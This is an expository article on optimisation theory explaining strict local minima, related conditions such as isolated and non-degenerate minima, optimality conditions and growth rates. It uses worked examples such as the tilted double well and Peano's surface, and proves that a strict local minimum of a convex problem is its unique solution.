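# Strict local minima as solutions: what they guarantee in convex problems and why they fail in non-convex ones

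## Objectives, minima and what counts as a solution

Optimisation means making some quantity, such as the fuel a flight burns or the error of a statistical model, as small as possible by choosing the numbers it depends on. A strict local minimum is a point where the quantity is lower than at every other point nearby. Most practical methods improve a candidate in small steps and stop when no small step helps, so at best they find a point that is lower than its neighbours. Whether such a point counts as a solution depends on the problem. In a convex problem, roughly one whose graph is a single bowl, a strict local minimum is the one best answer. A non-convex problem may have many strict local minima of very different quality, or none at all. Much of the current interest in the question comes from training neural networks, which is usually a non-convex problem.

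### Height, slope and curvature

The objective is the function f that a method is meant to minimize; in machine learning it is usually called the loss. Its inputs are the parameters, a list of d numbers w = (w₁, …, w_d). We can picture w as a position on a map and f(w) as the height of the ground there. Hazan (2019), in *Lecture Notes*, gives the example of a spam filter. Each email is represented by a vector of ones and zeros that records which words it contains, and is labeled spam or not spam. The parameters are the weights of a rule that separates the two kinds, and the objective is the rule's average error over the emails. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights on the connections, and the objective is again an average error over data.

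The gradient ∇f(w) is the vector of first partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length is the steepness in that direction. The Hessian ∇²f(w) is the matrix of second partial derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes as w changes. Its eigenvectors give perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the curvature of f in that direction, positive where f bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. Where the gradient is zero, moving a short distance t along an eigenvector changes f by about λt²/2.

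A critical point (many textbooks write "stationary point") is a point where the gradient is zero, so the ground is level. Several quite different things can happen on level ground:

- A global minimum is a point w* with f(w*) ≤ f(w) for every allowed w. No ground anywhere is lower.
- A local minimum satisfies the same inequality for all w within some distance r > 0 of w*. No ground in the neighbourhood is lower, whatever lies beyond it.
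- A strict local minimum satisfies f(w*) < f(w) for every other w within distance r. It is the bottom of a pit, with no level floor to wander along.
- A local maximum is a local minimum upside down, and a saddle is a critical point with both higher and lower ground arbitrarily close to it, like a mountain pass.

Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, also define a second-order point as a critical point where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. They note that, for smooth functions, every strict local minimum is a local minimum, every local minimum is a second-order point, and every second-order point is a critical point. The converses are all false. Chen (2025), in *Lecture 3*, gives the example of a constant function, where every point is a local minimum but none is strict. The origin is a second-order point of x³ because the slope and curvature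 are both zero there, but it is not a local minimum because the function takes lower values to the left.

Convexity needs two definitions. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points; a disc qualifies and a crescent does not. A function f on a convex set is convex if, for any two points u and v and any α between 0 and 1,

f(αu + (1 − α)v) ≤ αf(u) + (1 − α)f(v).

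A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. The standard picture is a bowl, but a flat floor and a sloping plane are also convex. A convex problem involves minimizing a convex function over a convex set, and any local minimum of such a problem is global, as Boyd and Vandenberghe state in *Convex Optimization*.

Gradient descent is the simplest method for going downhill. From the current point w_t it moves to

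w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇f(w_t),

where the positive number η is the step size. Someone walking down a hillside in fog does much the same, feeling for the slope underfoot and stepping against it. As η shrinks towards zero the sequence of steps becomes a smooth path, the gradient flow, which obeys dw/dt = −∇f(w). The course notes *Imperfect Bifurcations and Catastrophes* suggest the image of a ball that rolls through honey, and the honey matters: it removes momentum, so the ball cannot coast up the far side of a valley. Critical points are the places where neither method moves. The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which the method ends up there, much as a lake has a catchment from which all the rain drains into it.

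### The tilted double well

One function of a single variable is enough to show most of these ideas at work:

f(x) = (x² − 1)² + c·x.

The constant c tilts the graph. At c = 0 the graph looks like a rounded W, with minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum between them at 0. Both minima are strict, and both are global because the function equals 0 at each. A strict minimum therefore need not be unique, since strictness only compares a point with those near it. The function is not convex, because the straight line between the two minima stays at height 0 while the graph between them rises to 1.

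Setting c = 0.3 raises the right side and lowers the left. The wells' heights are then close to 0.3 on the right and −0.3 on the left, the values they would have if the wells stayed exactly at ±1.

| c | Critical point x | Value f(x) | Second derivative | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 8 | strict local minimum, global |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | local maximum |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | strict local minimum, global |
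| 0.3 | −1.036 | −0.305 | 8.87 | strict local minimum, global |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 1.011 | −3.93 | local maximum |
| 0.3 | 0.960 | 0.294 | 7.06 | strict local minimum, not global |

The last row is a problem because 0.960 is a strict local minimum just as −1.036 is, but its objective value is about 0.6 higher. Physicists call such a minimum metastable. In Galileo Unbound's *Biased Double-well Potential*, a ball that starts in the left well stays there even after a growing bias has raised that well above the right one, because the barrier between them blocks it.

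Gradient descent behaves like the ball. The derivative of f at c = 0.3 is 4x³ − 4x + 0.3. At x = 0.08 it is about −0.018, so small steps move the point right to the minimum at 0.960. At x = 0.07 it is about +0.021, and the point moves left to −1.036. Under gradient flow, every point to the right of the maximum at 0.075 is in the basin of the worse minimum. Finite steps, however, can cross the maximum. Starting from x = 2 with η = 0.1, the first step has length 2.43 and lands at −0.43, and later steps converge to the better minimum. Gradient flow from the same starting point converges to 0.960.

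Increasing the tilt c beyond 8/(3√3), about 1.54, removes the right-hand well and leaves f with a single critical point, its global minimum. Lecture notes from Harvard University show the same effect with similar functions, where x⁴ − x² has two minima and a maximum, but x⁴ − x² − 2x has only one critical point, at x = 1.

Adding y² to f gives a function on the plane with the same two wells, now on the line y = 0, but the old maximum at x = 0.075 becomes a saddle point. The Hessian there has eigenvalues −3.93 along x and 2 along y, so the new function decreases towards the wells and increases in both directions along y. Fang, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Double Well Potential Function and Its Optimization in The n-dimensional Real Space*, study the whole family of such functions in n variables. Leaving aside unbounded and singular cases, they conclude that a double well has at most one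 local minimum that is not global, which makes it a mild example of non-convexity.

The function (x² + y² − 1)², a simple version of the Mexican hat, is zero on the unit circle and positive everywhere else. Every point on the circle is a global minimum, but none is strict, because the function has the same value at neighbouring points on the circle. At each of these minima, the Hessian has eigenvalue 8 perpendicular to the circle and 0 along it.

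### What a solution concept has to do

A solution concept is the condition a point must meet to count as an answer to the problem. We choose it before choosing an algorithm. A University of Washington course on nonlinear programming, for example, begins by defining "solution" in both a global and a local sense.

Game theory has explicit criteria for such a condition. Its solution concepts are equilibria, which are predictions of how rational players will act. In *The Search for Equilibrium Concepts*, Papadimitriou (2008) says that an equilibrium should exist in every game, be convincing as a prediction, and be efficient for a computer to find. For minimisation, the corresponding criteria are existence (the problem has a point of the required kind), relevance (such a point is what the person who posed the problem wanted) and tractability (a method can find the point, and recognise it, in reasonable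 time).

These can conflict, as the history of the Nash equilibrium shows. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player picks a single action that is a best reply to the others' actions. Such an equilibrium is a credible prediction where one exists, but rock-paper-scissors has none. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. But finding one may be intractable. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou give strong evidence that no efficient general algorithm can do it. They conclude that an equilibrium which would take lifetimes of the universe to compute is a poor prediction of what people will do.

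In minimisation, the global minimum is relevant by definition, since the goal is to find the smallest value. By a theorem of Weierstrass, it exists whenever the objective is continuous and the allowed set is closed and bounded. Otherwise it can fail to exist. For example, eˣ on the whole real line approaches 0 but never reaches it. The weakness of the global minimum is tractability. A critical point is easy to recognise by evaluating the gradient, but the condition has little relevance on its own, since the top of the barrier at 0.075 also satisfies it. The strict local minimum is intermediate between the two. It excludes the barrier but still admits both wells, and the Mexican hat shows that a problem can have infinitely many global minima and no strict local minimum.

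People also give up relevance on purpose, before any search begins. The owner of a spam filter wants to misclassify as few emails as possible. The number of misclassified emails is a jagged, non-convex function of the weights, so the common practice, as Hazan describes it, is to minimise a convex substitute such as the hinge loss, which penalises each email by how far it falls short of a safe margin on the right side of the boundary. The substitute's minimum is tractable, and its relevance depends on how well the substitute tracks the number of misclassified emails.

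Ahmadi and Zhang treat the tractability of two tasks separately. The first is deciding whether a given point is, say, a local minimum, and the second is deciding whether a function has one and finding it. Solving one does not automatically solve the other. A test for local minimality does not locate a minimum, and a search procedure might reliably reach certain minima that are easy to verify even if recognising an arbitrary one were hard.

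### Why local conditions stand in for global minima

In *Basic Properties of Solutions and Algorithms*, Luenberger and Ye write that the goal of a minimisation problem is to find a global minimum, but that in practice people must often settle for a local one because calculus and step-by-step search can only compare the values of nearby points.

The right-hand well of the example shows that such comparisons cannot by themselves establish a global minimum. At x = 0.960 the tilted double well has value 0.294, slope zero and second derivative 7.06. The parabola 0.294 + 3.53(x − 0.960)² has the same value, slope and second derivative there, but this point is its global minimum. A method that has only these three numbers cannot tell the two functions apart, although the double well has a lower value two units to the left. Hazan describes the difficulty of optimisation in these terms: "global optimality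 cannot be verified on the basis of local properties". Convexity matters so much because it makes local properties sufficient.

Searching a wider region for lower points helps in one dimension but soon becomes hopeless in many. Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization*, repeat a classical argument for objectives on the n-dimensional unit cube whose slope never exceeds a bound M. They divide the cube into cells of side 2ε/M and take an objective that is zero everywhere except in one cell, where it dips to −ε at the centre. A method that uses only values and derivatives at the points it visits finds zero for both until it lands in that cell, so in the worst case it must try every cell. With M = 2 and ε = 0.01, there are 100 cells along each axis. Ten variables then give 10²⁰ cells, and modern neural networks have far more than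 ten variables.

That argument depends on the dip being hidden from the method, but finding a global minimum is still hard in general when the complete formula for the objective is known. Danilova and colleagues also give a polynomial of degree four that encodes a puzzle: given whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ, can one choose plus and minus signs so that a₁ ± a₂ ± … ± aₙ = 0? For 3, 1, 2 the answer is yes, because 3 − 1 − 2 = 0; for 3, 1, 1 it is no. The polynomial is a sum of terms that are never negative, and they are all zero only when the first coordinate is 1, every other coordinate is 1 or −1, and the signed sum is zero. Its global minimum is therefore zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The puzzle is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one in decades. Computing the value of a global minimum,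 even without finding where it occurs, is therefore at least as hard in general as solving the puzzle.

Both results concern the worst case, so particular problems may still be easy. Danilova and colleagues list three ways to proceed: find hidden structure that makes the problem convex, restrict attention to a class of non-convex objectives on which simple methods provably succeed, or change the goal to a critical point or local minimum. Changing the goal requires the weakest assumptions about the objective, and it also describes what software returns. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025), for instance, treats global minimisers as a benchmark and concentrates on local minimisers and a weaker kind of stationary point, because iterative algorithms typically reach those.

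In practice even the local conditions are approximate, because an iterative method rarely lands exactly on a critical point. Hazan accepts a point as a "second-order local minimum" if the gradient has length at most ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√ε. With ε = 0.01, the tilted double well at c = 0.3 has three short intervals where the slope is small enough, one around each critical point. The second derivative must also be at least −0.1, which rules out the interval around the barrier, where it is about −3.9, but not the other two. The test does not measure how good an accepted point is. Boyd and Vandenberghe write that local methods "provide no information about how suboptimal the point found is".

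## Strict, isolated and non-degenerate minima told apart

Slope and curvature do not always settle whether a point is a strict minimum. Both x⁴ and −x⁴ have zero slope and curvature at 0, but x⁴ has a strict minimum there and −x⁴ has a maximum. Strictness depends only on the function's values near the point, but it is often confused with three stronger conditions. A non-degenerate minimum is a critical point at which every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive. An isolated local minimum has no other local minimum within some distance of it, and an isolated critical point has no other critical point within some distance.

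### The chain of implications

Take an objective with continuous second derivatives and no constraints. Each condition in this list implies the one below it:

1. non-degenerate minimum
2. local minimum that is an isolated critical point
3. isolated local minimum
4. strict local minimum
5. local minimum
6. second-order point
7. critical point

The top link needs the most work. Let H be the Hessian at a non-degenerate minimum w*, and let σ > 0 be its smallest eigenvalue. The gradient is zero at w*, so for a short displacement p Taylor's theorem gives

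f(w* + p) = f(w*) + ½pᵀHp + o(‖p‖²),

where o(‖p‖²) stands for an error that becomes negligible next to ‖p‖² as p shrinks. The middle term is at least σ‖p‖²/2. Close enough to w* the error cancels at most half of that, which leaves

f(w* + p) ≥ f(w*) + σ‖p‖²/4.

So w* is a strict local minimum. Grasmair (2024), in *Theory of Unconstrained Optimisation*, expands the gradient in the same way. The gradient at w* + p is Hp plus a small error, and it has a positive component along p for every short non-zero p. It is therefore non-zero at every other point near w*, so w* is an isolated critical point.

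Every local minimum of a smooth function is a critical point, so if a local minimum has a neighbourhood with no other critical points, that neighbourhood has no other local minima either.

An isolated local minimum is always strict. To prove this, suppose that w* is a local minimum but not a strict one. Then there are other points v, as close to w* as we like, with the same value. Choose one inside a ball around w* where no point has a lower value than w*. A smaller ball around v fits inside that ball, so v is also a local minimum. Since we can find such a v as close to w* as we like, w* is not isolated. *Fundamentals of Unconstrained Optimization* (Bryant, 2026) includes this implication in a set of lemmas checked by computer.

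By definition, every strict local minimum is a local minimum, and every second-order point is a critical point. Every local minimum is a second-order point by the two standard necessary conditions.

### The optimality conditions

Textbooks state three conditions for an unconstrained problem:

- First-order necessary condition: the gradient is zero at every local minimum.
- Second-order necessary condition: the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at a local minimum.
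- Second-order sufficient condition: a critical point where every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive is a strict local minimum.

The Taylor argument above proves the sufficient condition. To prove the necessary conditions, we show that if either one fails, some small step lowers f. If the gradient g is not zero, the step −tg with small t > 0 changes f by about −t‖g‖², which is negative. If the gradient is zero but the Hessian has an eigenvalue λ < 0, a small step of length t along a corresponding eigenvector changes f by about λt²/2, which is also negative.

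Critical points whose smallest Hessian eigenvalue is exactly zero meet the necessary conditions but not the sufficient ones. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Unconstrained Optimization* compares the earlier example x³ with |x|³ and −|x|³. All three have zero slope and zero curvature at 0, but |x|³ has a minimum there, −|x|³ has a maximum, and x³ has neither. For quadratic functions, slope and curvature are enough to identify local minima even at such points. Ahmadi and Zhang note that every second-order point of a quadratic is a local minimum, and that it is strict exactly when the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. For polynomials of degree four or higher, deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is NP-hard in general.

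In one variable, higher derivatives can usually determine whether a critical point is a strict minimum when the second derivative is zero. If the first non-zero derivative at the point has even order, the point is a strict minimum when that derivative is positive and a strict maximum when it is negative. If the order is odd, the point is neither. The rule gives no answer for e^(−1/x²), with value 0 at 0, because all its derivatives at 0 are zero, even though it has a strict minimum there.

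A local minimum of a function of one variable is also a local minimum of each of its Taylor polynomials there, but this can fail with several variables. For example, (y − x²)² + x⁴ has a strict minimum at the origin, the only point where both squares are zero. It expands to y² − 2x²y + 2x⁴, so its third-degree Taylor polynomial at the origin is y² − 2x²y. On the parabola y = x² this polynomial equals −x⁴, so the origin is not a local minimum of it. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* (2020) has to add a penalty term to the Taylor polynomials to get a result similar to the one-variable case. In *Optimality of orders one to three and beyond*, Cartis, Gould and Toint (2017) derive necessary conditions of every order for problems with constraints, and conclude that those beyond the third are very difficult to verify in general.

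### Where the converses fail

None of the implications in the chain holds in reverse. Each function below meets one condition at the origin but fails a stronger one. Functions whose formulas divide by zero at the origin are defined to be 0 there.

| Function | The origin is | The origin is not |
|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | a minimum and an isolated critical point | non-degenerate |
| ∫ e^(−1/s²)(1 + sin(1/s²)) ds, from 0 to \|x\| | an isolated local minimum | an isolated critical point |
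| x⁴(2 + cos(1/x)) | a strict local minimum | an isolated local minimum |
| (x + y)² | a local minimum | a strict local minimum |
| x³ | a second-order point | a local minimum |
| (y − x²)(y − 3x²) | a second-order point | a local minimum |
| −x² | a critical point | a second-order point |

The derivative of x⁴ is 4x³, which is zero only at 0, so the critical point is isolated. The second derivative, 12x², is also zero there, so a strict minimum can have no curvature.

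The integral comes from *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* (Absil and Kurdyka, 2006). To the right of 0, its slope is the integrand, which is never negative but falls to zero wherever sin(1/x²) = −1. Infinitely many such points accumulate at 0. At each of them the graph levels off and then keeps rising, so 0 is the only local minimum. This matters for gradient flow, which can come to rest at any of these points.

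The function x⁴(2 + cos(1/x)) lies between x⁴ and 3x⁴, because the bracket lies between 1 and 3. It is therefore positive everywhere except at 0, and the minimum there is strict. Its derivative is

x² sin(1/x) + 4x³ cos(1/x) + 8x³.

For small x the x² term outweighs the other two except where sin(1/x) is close to zero, so the derivative changes sign infinitely often as x approaches 0. The positive local minimizers, from largest to smallest, are at about x = 0.101, 0.063, 0.045 and so on without end, and the negative ones are at the same distances from 0. Each is a strict local minimizer at which the function is positive. They converge to 0, so every neighbourhood of the strict minimizer at 0 contains others.

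A strict minimum can fail to be isolated even when the function is very smooth. The second derivative of x⁴(2 + cos(1/x)) exists everywhere but is not continuous at 0, because it contains the term −cos(1/x). Rauch's *Gradient Systems* gives a smoother example, |X|²⁸(1 + sin²(1/|X|)/10), which has 27 continuous derivatives and circles of critical points arbitrarily close to a strict minimum. A factor in one of Absil and Kurdyka's constructions, e^(−1/y²)(y² + 1 + sin(1/y²)), has derivatives of every order and still has a strict minimum at 0 that is not isolated.

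For analytic functions, which agree with their Taylor series near every point, Absil and Kurdyka show that a strict local minimum, an isolated local minimum and a local minimum that is an isolated critical point are the same thing. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic, as are their sums, products and compositions. Non-degeneracy is still a stronger condition, since x⁴ has a strict local minimum at 0, where its second derivative is zero.

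The function (x + y)² is zero on the line y = −x and positive elsewhere, so every point on the line is a global minimum, but none is strict. All four entries of its Hessian are 2, which gives eigenvalue 4 across the line and 0 along it. The Hessian of x⁴ + y² at the origin also has one zero eigenvalue and one positive one, but the origin is a strict minimum. A zero eigenvalue at a minimum therefore means that a flat direction may exist, but doesn't prove that one does.

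The most deceptive entry is (y − x²)(y − 3x²). Giuseppe Peano published a surface of this kind in 1899 as a counterexample to a proposed test for extrema in two variables. On a straight line y = mx through the origin, with m not zero, the function equals

x²(m − x)(m − 3x),

which is positive for every non-zero x closer to 0 than |m|/3. On the horizontal axis it equals 3x⁴ and on the vertical axis y². The origin is therefore a strict minimum along every straight line through it. Yet on the parabola y = 2x² the two factors are x² and −x², and the function equals −x⁴. Points lower than the origin lie arbitrarily close to it. The distance |m|/3 explains how both can be true: it shrinks to zero as the line tilts towards the horizontal, so no single neighbourhood works for all the lines at once. A search that tries every direction from the origin, one line at a time, would find no small step that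 helps and would wrongly report a local minimum.

### How fast the objective rises

Strictness requires nearby values to be higher, but not by how much. A growth rate supplies the missing amount. Write r for the distance from w*, and let c be a positive constant. Near w*, the growth is

- linear if f(w) ≥ f(w*) + cr, in which case w* is a sharp minimum;
- quadratic if f(w) ≥ f(w*) + cr²;
- slower than quadratic if no such c exists, as with x⁴.

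For an objective with continuous second derivatives and no constraints, quadratic growth at a critical point is equivalent to non-degeneracy. The Taylor argument shows that non-degeneracy implies quadratic growth with c = σ/4. Conversely, growth at rate c implies that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least 2c. Without continuous second derivatives, the equivalence can fail. Chen gives the example x²(1 + sin²(1/x)), which is never below x² but has other local minima arbitrarily close to 0.

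The growth rate determines how precisely values can locate the minimum. Suppose we cannot distinguish two values that differ by less than ε. Any point whose value is within ε of the minimum then looks as good as the minimum itself. Such a point lies within ε/c of w* if growth is linear, within √(ε/c) if it is quadratic, and within (ε/c)^(1/4) if f rises like cr⁴. The distances for four functions with a strict minimum at 0 are:

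| Function | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| x² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ |
| x⁴ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| e^(−1/x²) | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Knowing the value of x² to sixteen decimals locates its minimum to eight decimals, but the same accuracy for e^(−1/x²) gives hardly any correct decimals in the position. The worse well of the tilted double well, at x = 0.960, has second derivative 7.06, so the function rises by about 3.53r² at a small distance r from the minimum. Values accurate to 10⁻⁶ therefore locate that minimum to within about 0.0005.

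Near a non-degenerate minimum, the gradient locates the minimum more precisely than the function value does. Grasmair's estimate implies that the gradient at distance r has length at least σr/2, so a point where the gradient is shorter than δ lies within 2δ/σ of the minimum, with no square root. This advantage shrinks at a degenerate minimum. For example, the slope of x⁴ is below 10⁻⁶ in magnitude everywhere within 0.006 of 0. Course slides from UC Irvine call local minima that fail the second-order sufficient condition "singular" and warn that common algorithms tend to be slow or erratic near them.

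Tilting the objective slightly has a similar effect. Adding 10⁻⁶x moves the minimum of x² by 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the minimum of x⁴ by about 0.006. It does not move the minimum of |x|, because the slope on either side is far steeper than the tilt.

A differentiable objective cannot have a sharp minimum in the interior of the allowed set. The gradient is zero at an interior minimum, so the objective's rise over a short distance r is negligible compared with r. An unconstrained sharp minimum therefore requires a kink, such as the one in |x| at 0. The neural network literature uses "sharpness" for a different property, usually the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

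Growth conditions also apply to problems with no strict minimum if we measure distance to the nearest minimum instead of to one chosen point. For example, (x + y)² is minimized everywhere on the line y = −x, and at distance r from that line it equals 2r². *On the nonmonotone linesearch for a class of infinite-dimensional nonsmooth problems* (2023) uses such a quadratic growth condition as a weaker substitute for strong convexity when proving fast convergence. *New Computational Guarantees for Solving Convex Optimization Problems with First Order Methods* (2015) uses the term "weak sharp minima" for minima that satisfy the corresponding linear condition.

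### What survives a change of coordinates

We have some choice in how to parameterize a problem. For example, we can measure a length in metres or centimetres, or replace a positive parameter by its logarithm. Suppose w = φ(u), where φ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. This change maps small neighbourhoods to small neighbourhoods and preserves the objective's values, so strict minima stay strict and isolated minima stay isolated.

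The curvature does change. At a critical point the new Hessian is JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of φ. The new curvature term along a direction v is the old one along Jv, so a non-degenerate minimum stays non-degenerate, but the size of the eigenvalues depends on J. In the tilted double well, setting x = 10u changes only the unit of length, yet it raises the second derivative at the worse minimum from 7.06 to 706. Near the minimum, distances change by at most a bounded factor, so linear and quadratic growth are both preserved, with a new constant c.

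A smooth, one-to-one change of variables can make a non-degenerate minimum degenerate if the inverse is not smooth. For example, x = u³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at 0. This substitution turns x² into u⁶, which still has a strict minimum at 0 but no curvature there.

Peano's example is easier to understand with the coordinate v = y − 2x², which turns (y − x²)(y − 3x²) into (v + x²)(v − x²) = v² − x⁴. The parabola y = 2x², along which the function falls, becomes the straight line v = 0. Having a minimum along every straight line therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike having a local minimum.

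### Minima on a boundary

The optimality conditions above assume that we can move slightly from w* in every direction. Constraints remove some of those directions, and the definition of a strict local minimum then compares w* only with allowed points nearby. On the interval from 0 to 1, f(x) = x has a strict minimum at 0 even though its slope there is 1, because all points with lower values lie outside the interval.

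*Theory of Constrained Optimization* works through minimising x₁ + x₂ over the disc of radius √2 around the origin. The gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so the function has no critical point, and its Hessian is zero. The disc still contains a strict minimum at (−1, −1), where the direction of steepest descent points straight out of the disc. Moving a short distance r along the circle raises the objective by about r²/2, and moving straight towards the centre raises it by √2·r, so over the whole disc the objective grows at least quadratically with distance from the minimum.

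Adding the constraint x₂ ≥ 0 leaves the upper half of the disc and moves the minimum to the corner at (−√2, 0). Every allowed point has the form (−√2 + a, b) with a, b ≥ 0. The objective at that point exceeds the minimum value by a + b, which is at least √(a² + b²), the point's distance from the corner. The minimum is therefore sharp, with c = 1. The sharpness comes from the corner of the allowed region, since the objective is smooth and has no kink.

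At a minimum w* on a boundary, the first-order condition is that ∇f(w*)·d ≥ 0 for every direction d along which allowed points approach w*, so no such direction leads downhill to first order. In the interior, both d and −d qualify, so the condition reduces to ∇f(w*) = 0. Dolecki and Greco (2010), in *Towards historical roots of necessary conditions of optimality*, traced the rule, in its form for maxima, to a book that Peano published in 1887, earlier than historians of optimisation had assumed. Hauser (2005), in *First Order Optimality Conditions for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, illustrates the condition with a ball on a frictionless slope, which comes to rest against a vertical wall because the wall's push cancels the sideways force of the slope.

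The second-order necessary condition can fail on a boundary as well. Another problem in *Theory of Constrained Optimization* is to minimise

−0.1(x₁ − 4)² + x₂²

over all points on or outside the unit circle. At (1, 0) the objective is −0.9, the gradient is (0.6, 0) and the Hessian has eigenvalues −0.2 and 2. In an unconstrained problem the gradient alone would rule the point out, and so would the negative eigenvalue. Here it is a strict local minimum. The objective rises at rate 0.6 as we move away from the circle along the x₁-axis, and by about 0.7r² over a short distance r along the circle itself. Further out along the axis it peaks at x₁ = 4, is back to −0.9 at x₁ = 7, and then falls without limit. The problem has a strict local minimum and no global minimum.

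## Why a strict local minimum of a convex problem is its solution

In the last example, the objective has a strict local minimum at (1, 0) but falls without limit further out, which cannot be detected from its values near (1, 0). But in a convex problem, the objective is lower at a strict local minimum than at every other allowed point, however far away.

### The proof

Let w* be a strict local minimum of a convex problem, so that f(w*) < f(w) for every other allowed w within some distance r. Suppose that some other allowed point v were at least as good, with f(v) ≤ f(w*). The points on the segment from w* to v are

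z = (1 − α)w* + αv, with 0 < α ≤ 1.

Every z is allowed, because the set is convex. The function is convex too, so

f(z) ≤ (1 − α)f(w*) + αf(v) ≤ f(w*).

The distance from w* to z is α‖v − w*‖, so z is within distance r of w* when α is small enough. This z is an allowed point different from w*, and its value is no higher than the value at w*, which contradicts strictness. So there is no such v, and w* is the unique global minimum.

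Conversely, a unique solution is a strict local minimum, because the objective is lower there than at every other feasible point, including nearby ones. A convex problem therefore has a strict local minimum if and only if it has exactly one solution.

In notes for a Princeton course, Ahmadi proves the corresponding result for local minima that need not be strict. The proof supposes that some point v is strictly better than w*. The segment from w* to v then contains strictly better points arbitrarily close to w*, so w* cannot be a local minimum. Every local minimum of a convex problem is therefore global, but without strictness there may be many of them.

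The segment also shows how quickly the objective must rise. Suppose that f exceeds f(w*) by at least m at every allowed point at distance exactly r from w*. For an allowed v at a larger distance R, take the point z on the segment at distance r, which has α = r/R. The convexity inequality rearranges to

f(v) − f(w*) ≥ (f(z) − f(w*))/α ≥ mR/r.

A convex objective cannot level off once it has started to rise. If it is 0.01 higher everywhere at distance 1 from a strict local minimum than at the minimum itself, it is at least 1 higher everywhere at distance 100.

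### What the gradient tells us

For a differentiable convex function, the slope at one point limits the value at every other. When we move a fraction t of the way from w to v, convexity gives

(f(w + t(v − w)) − f(w))/t ≤ f(v) − f(w).

As t shrinks to zero the left side becomes ∇f(w)·(v − w), and so

f(v) ≥ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w).

The tangent plane at any point thus lies on or below the whole graph. If the gradient at w is zero, the inequality reduces to f(v) ≥ f(w) for every v, so w is a global minimum.

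With constraints, the condition from the previous section is that the objective does not decrease to first order in any allowed direction. Ahmadi's notes show that in a convex problem this condition is sufficient as well as necessary for a global minimum. In the example of minimising x₁ + x₂ over the disc of radius √2, the gradient at (−1, −1) is (1, 1). Its dot product with the displacement to any other point (a, b) of the disc is a + b + 2, which is always positive, so (−1, −1) is the global minimum.

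For smooth convex objectives without constraints, the seven conditions in the previous section's chain reduce to three. Critical points, second-order points and local minima are all global minima. A strict local minimum, an isolated local minimum or a local minimum that is an isolated critical point is the unique global minimum. Non-degeneracy is still a stronger condition, since x⁴ is convex and has a unique global minimum at 0, but its second derivative there is zero.

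A zero slope is enough here only because we know the function is convex. Convexity is a property of the whole function and can be hard to verify. Deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is convex is NP-hard, according to a result that Ahmadi cites. In practice, people mostly avoid the question by building objectives from parts they know to be convex.

### Removing one premise at a time

The function f(x) = x is convex, but suppose the allowed set consists of two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Then 2 is a strict local minimum, since every other allowed point near it lies to its right. It is not the solution, because f(2) = 2 and f(0) = 0. The segment from 2 to 0 leaves the allowed set immediately, so it contains no other allowed point near 2 that could serve as z in the proof.

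If only whole numbers are allowed, every whole number is a strict local minimum of every function, because no other whole number lies within distance ½ of it.

The function must be convex, not just the set. On the interval from −1 to 2, −x² has strict local minima at both ends, with values −1 and −4, so the left endpoint is a strict local minimum but not the solution. The segment between the endpoints lies in the set, but the function rises to 0 along it.

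Without strictness, the solution need not be unique. The convex function max(|x| − 1, 0) is zero from −1 to 1 and rises on either side. Every point of that interval is a global minimum, and none is strict.

The proof uses only one consequence of convexity, that f on a segment never exceeds the larger of its values at the two endpoints. Some non-convex functions, such as √|x|, also have this property.

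### Strict convexity is not strictness of a minimum

A function is strictly convex if the inequality that defines convexity is strict whenever u and v differ and α lies strictly between 0 and 1. Its graph therefore contains no straight pieces. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum over a convex set. By the argument in Ahmadi's notes, if it had two, both would have the lowest value, but the point halfway between them would have a lower one, which is impossible.

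Strict convexity is a property of the whole function, whereas the strictness of a minimum concerns one point and its neighbours. Neither guarantees the other:

| Convex function | Strictly convex? | Strict minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| x² | yes | yes, at 0 |
| eˣ | yes | no, it has no minimum |
| \|x\| | no | yes, at 0 |
| max(\|x\| − 1, 0) | no | no, its minima fill an interval |

The graph of |x| consists of two straight pieces, so the function is not strictly convex, but it has a strict minimum at 0. Strict convexity allows at most one minimum but does not guarantee that one exists. For example, eˣ is strictly convex and has no minimum.

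### What strong convexity adds

A function f is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if f(w) − (μ/2)‖w‖² is still convex. For an objective with continuous second derivatives, this means that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least μ at every point. Neither eˣ nor x⁴ qualifies: the curvature of eˣ approaches zero to the left, and that of x⁴ is zero at 0. If f is differentiable, the tangent inequality gains a quadratic term:

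f(v) ≥ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (μ/2)‖v − w‖².

The graph now lies on or above a bowl of curvature μ that touches it at w, not merely above a plane.

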